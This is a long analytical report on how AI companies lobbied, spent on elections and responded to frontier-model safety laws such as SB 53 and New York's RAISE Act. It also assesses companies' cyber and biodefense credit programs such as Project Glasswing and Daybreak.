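After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup.

The group's report, published in June 2025, advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the industry's preferred measure of danger. SB 53 follows this advice by excluding harm caused by information that is available elsewhere in much the same form.

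But the group also concluded that developers know more about these risks than anyone else and should have to share what they know. It compared developers with tobacco companies, which concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. It recommended public disclosure, mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Anthropic summed up the approach as "trust but verify".

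This made it much harder to cite a lack of evidence against upstream rules, as Casado had done, because the group's proposed rules would supply some of that evidence.

### A lighter bill

SB 53 became even less demanding as it moved through the legislature. To satisfy opponents, Wiener removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed whistleblower protections for contractors, including outside safety testers. Companies no longer had to publish assessments of models they use only internally, but they must still send the state confidential summaries.

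Without audits, the state has to verify a company's claims mainly through the company's own documents and employees. The final law therefore omits much of the verification the working group recommended, including independent evaluation.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025. The bill left out or softened nearly everything the company still objected to in SB 1047. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its letter to legislators said the bill would formalize what it and several competitors already did. It worried that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure.

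If a law mostly requires what a company already does, the company's endorsement is weak evidence of its motives. Still, no other frontier developer registered support.

OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both. The European code is in some ways stricter than SB 53, so OpenAI wasn't simply trying to avoid safety work. But its federal agreement was voluntary, and under this proposal a developer with only such an agreement could have been exempt from every state duty.

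The final version of SB 53 lets California accept reports made under a federal incident-reporting standard, but only if that standard is at least as strict as the state's own. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step toward a common approach with the federal government.

Meta was milder about SB 53 than about SB 1047. Before the signing, it called SB 53 a step toward balancing safety and innovation but said the bill needed improvement. Afterward, it called the law a positive step. This response is consistent with its earlier complaint, since SB 53 requires developers of open-weight models to disclose risks but doesn't make them responsible for what others do with downloaded copies.

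### Who opposed it anyway

Five business groups registered outright opposition to SB 53: the Business Software Association, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and a federation of Los Angeles businesses. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Insights Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the bill's latest changes.

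The Chamber, CCIA and TechNet explained their position in a joint letter, mostly arguing about details. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before paying a fine, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, stronger protection for trade secrets, and a clear statement that a developer isn't responsible for a model that somebody else has substantially modified. They called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error". Only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue could owe it, so the fine for each violation would be at most 0.2% of a company's annual revenue.

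The three groups also complained that the bill focused on large companies, since a small developer could build an equally dangerous model. They had a point, and the working group had warned against thresholds based on company size. But the Chamber had argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would devastate startups, and in an alert that August it also said the bill would let cheaper dangerous models go unchecked. Probably only a threshold based on a model's abilities would have satisfied both complaints, and Meta said nobody yet knew how to test those abilities.

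Andreessen Horowitz also objected. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said after the signing that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for startups but made the mistake of regulating how companies develop the technology.

The cost to startups doesn't explain that objection well. Few startups train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those that do are exempt from most of the law if they earn less than $500 million. For each new model, such a startup has to publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. In its own roadmap, the firm proposes that Congress require very similar "AI model facts". The startup also has to report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but neither costs much unless something goes wrong.

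### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The industry later spent money to oppose the congressional campaign of one of its sponsors, state assemblyman Alex Bores. The bill was stricter than SB 53 but less strict than SB 1047. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it had no shutdown requirement.

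The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same maximum fines for a model trained with $100 million of computing, the smallest it covered.

Investors attacked the bill immediately. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it "yet another stupid, stupid state level AI bill". Even Anthropic had doubts, and its co-founder Jack Clark worried that smaller companies could face fines of millions of dollars for technical violations. The sponsors replied that the bill didn't apply to small companies.

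Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and they passed the amendments early in 2026. Most of the new text comes from SB 53. The amended law applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

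New York's bill originally banned some releases, but the final version, like California's law, required disclosure instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and again asked for a federal law. In both states, developers became more supportive as the proposals dropped the power to stop a release.

### The first year under SB 53

Anthropic published a compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Other large developers already had safety policies they could adapt.

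The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, made the first public accusation in February. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, and that the company had released this one without them. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods and that it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

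The dispute shows how much SB 53 depends on what a developer chooses to write. Because a vague promise is hard to break, the law gives a company's lawyers a reason to make the framework less precise. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 would have been harder to satisfy with a vague or weakened framework, because a court could have considered whether the company's precautions were reasonable as well as whether it had followed them.

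The public will learn little about incident reports for some time. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first summary isn't due until January 1, 2027. That summary will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, so people outside the government won't be able to tell how many incidents each developer has reported, if any.

### Cost, state power or the rules themselves

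Cost and liability best explain how most of the large developers responded. Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, which could have stopped their releases and made them pay damages, but accepted SB 53, which did neither. Anthropic was willing to accept some liability in 2024, but it too became more enthusiastic as the burden fell.

OpenAI's stated objection to state regulation is less convincing. It welcomed the New York law when Congress had passed nothing comparable, and by mid-2026 it was praising the laws of three states. Those laws are similar, so they cause little of the patchwork OpenAI had warned about in 2024, but SB 1047 had no other state's law to conflict with at the time because it would have been the first of its kind. Anthropic was more accurate about the chances of a federal law. It told Newsom in 2024 that Congress probably wouldn't act in time, and more than two years later Congress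 still hadn't passed one.

Andreessen Horowitz comes closest to opposing upstream rules on principle, at least when a state makes them. It still opposed SB 1047 after Wiener had addressed many of its complaints, and it also opposed RAISE and SB 53, though SB 53 requires very little of startups. Its roadmap does, however, accept a few disclosure requirements if Congress sets them.

The trade groups' positions are harder to interpret because each group speaks for many companies. Google and Meta both belong to CCIA, which was still asking for changes to SB 53 only days before the legislature passed it. A developer can leave the opposition to its trade group and take a friendlier position under its own name.

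## Lobbying and election spending on AI rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require licenses for powerful models, and over the following weeks he told governments around the world that AI needed regulation. OpenAI had tried to soften the European Union's AI Act during part of the previous year. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described the effort using documents TIME obtained from the European Commission.

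### OpenAI and Meta in Brussels

The draft act put its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and education. These providers would have to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI argued that general-purpose models should not automatically fall into this category. It wrote that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although somebody could use it for a high-risk purpose. Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties belonged with companies that set out to use AI for such a purpose. This use-based regulation would put most of the burden on the developers' customers.

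Developers at first got most of what they wanted. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It also left out an amendment, which OpenAI had opposed, that would have covered models whose output people could mistake for human work. It gave developers of large models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. The final act is stricter, and the Commission can now enforce its duties on developers of the largest models.

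Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate", which is a little harsh. OpenAI supported a separate category for large models, and a company can consistently want licenses for the most powerful future models while thinking that GPT-3 needs no special rules. OpenAI also wanted to make urgent safety updates, which could protect users, without waiting for a new official assessment. But a Commission official recalled that at a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI's staff did not say what good regulation would look like. In the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

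In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet the act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta still had to show in some other way that it complied with the act. If its objections were unrelated to safety, for example to the code's provisions on copyright, Meta could have signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Elon Musk's xAI did.

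### What lobbying reports show

Companies that lobby the US government have to report every quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and Anthropic $280,000. By 2025 each was spending about $3 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

The older technology companies spend far more. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* counts $71 million in lobbying spending in 2025 by eight technology, AI and social media companies. Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* gives Meta's share of that total, and Raw Story gives the shares of Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. For 2026, the table uses Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) for Meta and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene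 pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, for the others.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Federal lobbying in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $5.9 million (third quarter only) |
| Google | $16.6 million (all of Alphabet) | About $6.5 million (first half) |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $5 million (first half) |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million (first half) |
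| OpenAI | Almost $3 million | $2.2 million (first half) |

It is hard to tell from these totals what a company wanted, because they cover many subjects. Google's lobbyists worked on at least a dozen bills about AI and children's online safety in late 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia raised its spending from $640,000 to $4.9 million in a year when it was trying to sell more of its chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a much larger figure for 2025, almost $130 million, which is what lobbying firms earned from AI-related work for all their clients.

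Companies also rarely state their positions in the reports. Anthropic's lobbyists raised export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), but another company could list the same three issues and seek opposite policies. The rise in spending is therefore hard to interpret. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

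### A moratorium with nothing in return

Companies' aims in the 2025 fight over state laws are much clearer. That May, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The clause was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

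Senate Republicans rewrote the clause in June so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they didn't comply. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* mentions $500 million in new grants, while The Spokesman-Review reports that the condition applied to a $42.5 billion program. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

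Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the moratorium, briefly agreed with Ted Cruz on a compromise that would have cut it to five years and exempted certain state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell said this still gave the industry "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Cruz in the majority. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators had little to gain from voting to keep a clause that was certain to lose.

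Neither version of the moratorium would have imposed a federal duty on developers in exchange. Duffy reported for CNN that some technology executives wanted one federal law to replace the patchwork of state laws (*US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*), but the moratorium would have started without such a law. With ten years of protection from the states, companies would have had much less reason to help Congress pass one. OpenAI had at least offered voluntary testing when it asked for relief from state laws that March, and Anthropic opposed the moratorium.

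The moratorium also fits badly with the argument for regulating use. Duffy reports that it would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws, including rules on sexually explicit and political deepfakes. Those rules govern how people use AI, which is what the industry says regulation should cover. A supporter could reply that ordinary laws against fraud and harassment would have remained. Still, someone who mainly objected to rules on building models could have asked Congress to block only those rules.

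### Leading the Future

About six weeks after the Senate vote, a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but they can't coordinate their spending with candidates and must disclose their donors.

The super PAC had raised $75.5 million by March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses federal election records. Four people gave $75 million of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) writes that such groups want to override state laws with a national framework and to defeat legislators who push for tougher rules.

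Their main target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary. Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future for Democratic races, spent $8.2 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, together spent $21.3 million on his race. If the rest of that money supported Bores, his side outspent the industry's by about $5 million.

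Hashim and Irwin report that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore removed an opponent without gaining an ally, though it may still have benefited if other legislators decided that sponsoring a safety bill was too risky. Sledge says the cryptocurrency industry used this strategy in 2024, when it built up a huge fund and spent it to punish candidates who opposed its preferred rules.

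Leading the Future also complicates OpenAI's change of position. Chris Lehane, who asked Congress for mandatory safety rules on OpenAI's behalf in September 2026, had helped found the super PAC. OpenAI isn't among its top donors, and the Brockmans can hold different views from the company. But for several months OpenAI praised state safety laws while its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to a campaign to override them.

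At the end of September, news broke that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. This was probably separate from the couple's original $25 million, which records still credited to them. Hashim and Irwin also report that the investor Ron Conway regretted donating and that Leading the Future raised nothing that quarter. The withdrawal is better evidence of OpenAI employees' views than of Brockman's.

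Meta set up separate groups for state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker, lists $65 million for two of them, including $20 million for California. It shows only $1.9 million in spending by Meta's groups up to June 22, 2026. Legislators who know about the other $63 million may still consider it when they vote.

### Anthropic's side

The Public First network supports stricter rules. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit. Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that Anthropic had given $40 million by November. That is about six times what the company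 spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026.

Anthropic was spending money to get rules that would bind it, which the theory of regulatory avoidance doesn't predict. But it could have had other motives. WYSU (2026) quotes Molly White, an independent researcher, as saying that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Citation Needed's *Public First* mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic wants policies that benefit it. For example, a testing law might slow its rivals.

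Anthropic also barred Public First Action from spending the company's donation on elections. The condition probably made little practical difference, because the donation could free other donors' money for elections. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The other $60 million was more than enough to pay for the network's campaigns.

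The public doesn't know who most of those other donors are, because a nonprofit like Public First Action doesn't have to name them, even though it gives money to super PACs that must name theirs. Jobs and Democracy, the network's super PAC for Democratic races, had received at least $15.4 million from the nonprofit by the end of September, according to Transformer. The super PAC's named donors include Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who gave $100,000. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized the nonprofit's secrecy, which looks especially bad because the group campaigns for disclosure by AI companies.

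### Money given, raised and spent

Press reports on this spending give totals from $28 million to more than $180 million, mostly because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides to super PACs and nonprofits, as of September 2026 (Campaign Legal Center) |
| Over $140 million | What Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised |
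| $80 million | What Public First Action said in June that it had raised |
| $75.5 million | What Leading the Future itself had reported raising by March 31 |
| $50.7 million | What the two networks spent on the primaries |
| $44.4 million | Spending for or against candidates by super PACs that favor strict rules, as of November 6 |
| $27.9 million | The same for super PACs that oppose strict rules |

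Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports Leading the Future's own total, which is almost twice what its main super PAC had raised. The difference presumably includes money held by the group's affiliates, and may also include promised gifts that never arrived. One affiliate is a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, as Citation Needed explains.

Adding up what each super PAC raised would count some money twice, because $24.5 million of the $25 million Think Big raised came from Leading the Future. A group's total spending also exceeds its independent expenditures, the legal term for spending on campaigning for or against candidates. Think Big had spent $23.1 million by mid-October, but its independent expenditures had reached only $18.8 million by December 1.

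The last two figures in the table are the best for comparing the sides because both count independent expenditures. Gage took them from Transformer's tracker. They are still approximate, since three weeks earlier Hashim and Irwin had given a slightly higher figure for Leading the Future, $28.4 million. The $44.4 million includes two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which campaign more against the industry's political power than for particular safety rules.

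On these figures, supporters of strict rules outspent opponents in the elections by about 60%. In October 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." That wasn't true of the elections, but it was closer to the truth about lobbying in 2025, when Meta alone spent more than eight times as much as Anthropic.

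The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and its Republican counterpart had sent over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence, according to Birnbaum (2026). If that is right, the groups' disclosures show voters how much they spent but not who ultimately received the money.

### What the midterms settled

Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the November general election and lost all of them. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's two safety bills, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

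Party affiliation probably explains the results better than AI money does. Gage notes that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of the losing Republicans might have lost anyway. The ads also didn't ask voters to choose an AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online ad campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

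Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or even crucial influence on how they voted. But a vote against a candidate over a data center's electricity use doesn't indicate a view on testing frontier models.

### Who lobbied for defense?

A company that sincerely prefers downstream measures should want the government to fund them. It would lobby for more cybercrime prosecutors, a bigger budget for CISA, and mandatory screening of DNA orders. It would have had good reason to do so in 2025, when the White House proposed cutting CISA's budget and missed its deadline for new screening rules.

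The biggest known campaigns by opponents of strict rules aimed to limit regulation. OpenAI used its paper in Brussels to try to keep its models out of a regulated category. The moratorium would have blocked state laws, and Leading the Future wants to override them. None of these efforts would fund investigators to pursue misuse. Congress was considering the cut to CISA in the same months as the moratorium, and Microsoft and Meta gave priority to the moratorium.

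Companies have expressed some support for downstream measures in their publications. Andreessen Horowitz has asked Congress to give enforcement agencies more money, and OpenAI endorsed California's gene synthesis bill in September 2026. But a recommendation in a policy paper costs very little compared with a $25 million donation, and OpenAI's endorsement came after it had begun asking for upstream rules too.

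Companies may still have lobbied for defense. "Cybersecurity" in Anthropic's report could mean CISA's budget, rules on models or something else, and a company can also lobby through a trade group. Lobbying reports often name specific bills, so an outsider could check which companies lobbied on the bill that funds CISA. To learn whether a company asked for a bigger budget, they would also need its letters to Congress or an account from someone who attended its meetings there.

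## Whether industry's defensive programs match its claims

It is hard to find out what a company's lobbyists asked Congress to spend on defense, but companies publicize their own defensive programs. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have announced over $1.2 billion in help for people who protect computer systems or prepare for pandemics. About nine-tenths of that consists mainly of free or discounted use of the donors' own models.

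### From $1 million to $1 billion

In June 2023, OpenAI set up a $1 million grant program for cybersecurity, paid in cash or credits. In February 2026, it offered $10 million in credits.

Anthropic's program, Project Glasswing, began that April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the new Mythos model to look for flaws, and they shared up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, writes in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) that $2.5 million went through the foundation to two open-source security groups and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

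Anthropic later expanded the program without announcing a larger sum. In June it added about 150 organizations, some of them in power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it began offering free scans to open-source projects on request. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports a program with 11 firms to bring Claude to people who defend industrial equipment.

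OpenAI made by far the largest pledge on September 3, 2026. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion of help to water systems, electric utilities, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. Daybreak is OpenAI's security service, open only to defenders the company has verified. OpenAI wants recipients to use the full $1 billion within six months.

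The announcement is unclear about what the $1 billion covers. One passage includes training, technical help and partnerships in the total, while another counts only subsidized access. A banner on the product page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, advertises "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". The announcement also doesn't specify how much of a subsidized bill a utility would still pay.

For biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life science research. Early users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, an organization that funds vaccines against epidemics. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* describes the support for outside developers as free use of the model, without giving a dollar value.

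In his 2026 essay on resilience, Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. The Foundation's better-known $25 billion pledge covers curing diseases as well as AI resilience, and has no deadline. In March 2026, Taylor expected the Foundation to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on medicine, jobs, resilience and community programs. The resilience grants were therefore about 13% of that year's planned spending and 0.5% of the long-term pledge.

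Other companies have contributed too. In 2023 Google's charitable arm pledged $20 million for university clinics where students help local organizations with their security. Google had also promised $10 billion over five years for cybersecurity in 2021, but that total is too broad to compare easily with a grant. Meta has given away software, including its Purple Llama tools for testing the security of AI models. Andreessen Horowitz's nonprofit for protecting infrastructure dates from October 2026, so it is too early to judge.

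| Date | Program | Amount and form | Status when announced | Main recipients | Could it win the donor customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | OpenAI cybersecurity grants | $1 million, cash or credits | Pledged | Security researchers | Partly |
| June 2023 | Google's university clinics | $20 million, cash | Pledged | Universities | Hardly |
| February 2026 | OpenAI cybersecurity grants | $10 million, credits | Pledged | Security teams | Yes |
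| April 2026 | Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million, credits | Pledged | Large companies, software maintainers | Yes |
| April 2026 | Project Glasswing | $4 million, cash | Donated | Open-source foundations | Hardly |
| 2026 | OpenAI Foundation resilience grants | Over $130 million, grants | Being finalized | Outside organizations | Hardly |
| 2026 | Rosalind Biodefense | Free model use, no sum given | Under way | Laboratories, vaccine developers | Yes |
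| Summer 2026 | OpenAI's help after the water attacks | Up to $1 million, credits and technical help | Offered, partly used | States and water utilities | Yes |
| September 2026 | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion, mostly credits | Pledged | Utilities, local governments, small banks | Yes |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's open-source scanner | Free scans, no sum given | Under way | Open-source projects | Possibly |

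### What a credit costs the donor

Credits normally cost the donor less than their list price. If serving a model costs 40% of that price, $1 billion in credits costs the donor $400 million.

The full cost also depends on how many credits people use and whether the free use replaces sales. It is roughly

u·L·(c + d(1 − c))

where L is the value of the credits at list price, u is the share that recipients use, c is the cost of serving the model as a share of the list price, and d is the share of the free use that takes the place of paid use. With c at 40% and no lost sales, the $1 billion costs $400 million if recipients use all of it and $200 million if they use half. If a fifth of the free use replaces sales, the cost of the whole program rises to $520 million.

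A donor that is short of chips could lose much more, because every hour of free use might be an hour it can't sell. In that case d is close to 1 and the credits cost about $1 billion. The headline figure is therefore the most the credits are likely to cost, and the real cost is probably much lower.

Credits can also bring in customers. A week after the $1 billion pledge, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) offered federal, state, local and tribal governments free licenses and half-price usage until the end of 2028. If serving the model costs 40% of the list price, OpenAI would still make a small profit at half price. The discount includes Daybreak Blue, the version for common defensive work, but not Daybreak Red, which is for harder tasks such as confirming that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

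A town could try Daybreak with free credits, come to rely on it, and buy it at a discount afterward. Glasswing works similarly. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to Mythos and $125 per million it produced.

Credits can still help their recipients. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the program's first progress report, describes how Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. But because credits can also win customers, offering them is weak evidence of a company's sincerity.

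### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

By May 22, 2026, six weeks after Glasswing launched, its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model.

Maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the program "a fantastic PR move" and complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. Anthropic had already answered some of this criticism. It said that it was still early in the usual 90-day period before publishing a flaw, that its count probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked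 it to send reports more slowly.

The 90-day period has since passed for the early reports. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) published these totals for all the open-source flaws its models had found:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
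| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Some reports were too recent to have been fixed, but that only partly explains the low rate. Figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) imply that maintainers had received roughly 2,500 reports by early September. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about three-quarters of the reports still had no patch two months later.

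VulnCheck, the security company that Garrity works for, is harsher. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference to two ways of counting. VulnCheck counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the total of 629 includes any fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. By the broader count, patches rose by 208 between September and November, from 421 to 629. That is far more than 15, but Anthropic's models added nearly 12,000 candidates in the same two months.

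VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But if defenders fix a flaw before anyone attacks it, the program has worked, so a low number of attacks fits either view. (VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which gives it an interest in the argument too.)

Its criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical severity, while the maintainers who assessed the same findings gave 51.3% of them those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for moving data across the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had nine still to assess. The outside firms' 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the findings they reviewed, and it includes duplicates and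 flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

Checking each report before sending it seems to help. Cornelißen's own small project verified 120 flaws before reporting them to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This is not an independent comparison, and 120 reports are far easier to check than 38,000. But Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) also identifies a shortage of people to validate findings as the main limit.

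These totals exclude the flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fixed in their own products, which Cornelißen notes outsiders can't see. Those fixes may well be Glasswing's largest benefit. Companies with paid engineers can fix flaws quickly. Users of Claude Security, a commercial tool running on a publicly available Claude model, patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Glasswing has probably made well-staffed organizations considerably safer, but it has done less for software that depends on volunteers.

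### What utilities have received

OpenAI's largest program is aimed at organizations with few staff. After the summer's attacks on water systems, and before the $1 billion pledge, OpenAI offered states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. It reports that teams used this help to review code and settings, write patches and confirm that they worked, without interrupting water service, but it doesn't say how many utilities were involved.

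The figures OpenAI does give are hard to interpret. Daybreak had 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in September, but these include security companies, defense organizations and police forces. OpenAI also held a meeting for utilities that together serve more than half the US population, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure "measures the utilities that came to a meeting."

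Better measures would be how many utilities have used their credits by March 2027 and how many dangerous flaws they have fixed. A large utility could use all its credits scanning old code without fixing any flaws, while a small one might need very little computing to find a controller exposed to the internet.

Companies argue that defenders mainly lack good tools and the expertise to use them. Zemlin makes this case for open-source maintainers, writing that only organizations with large budgets could once afford advanced security tools, and that free access is the only way to get them widely adopted. The Linux Foundation received some of Anthropic's money, but the argument is sensible. A maintainer who can't afford Mythos may be defending code against an attacker who has something similar. A senior Linux developer who had doubted AI-written patches later told Zemlin that some were "pretty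 good".

The argument is weaker for water utilities, because the precautions the five US agencies recommended don't require a frontier model. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many of these organizations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. A model can write a plan for replacing an old controller, but the utility still has to buy and install the new one.

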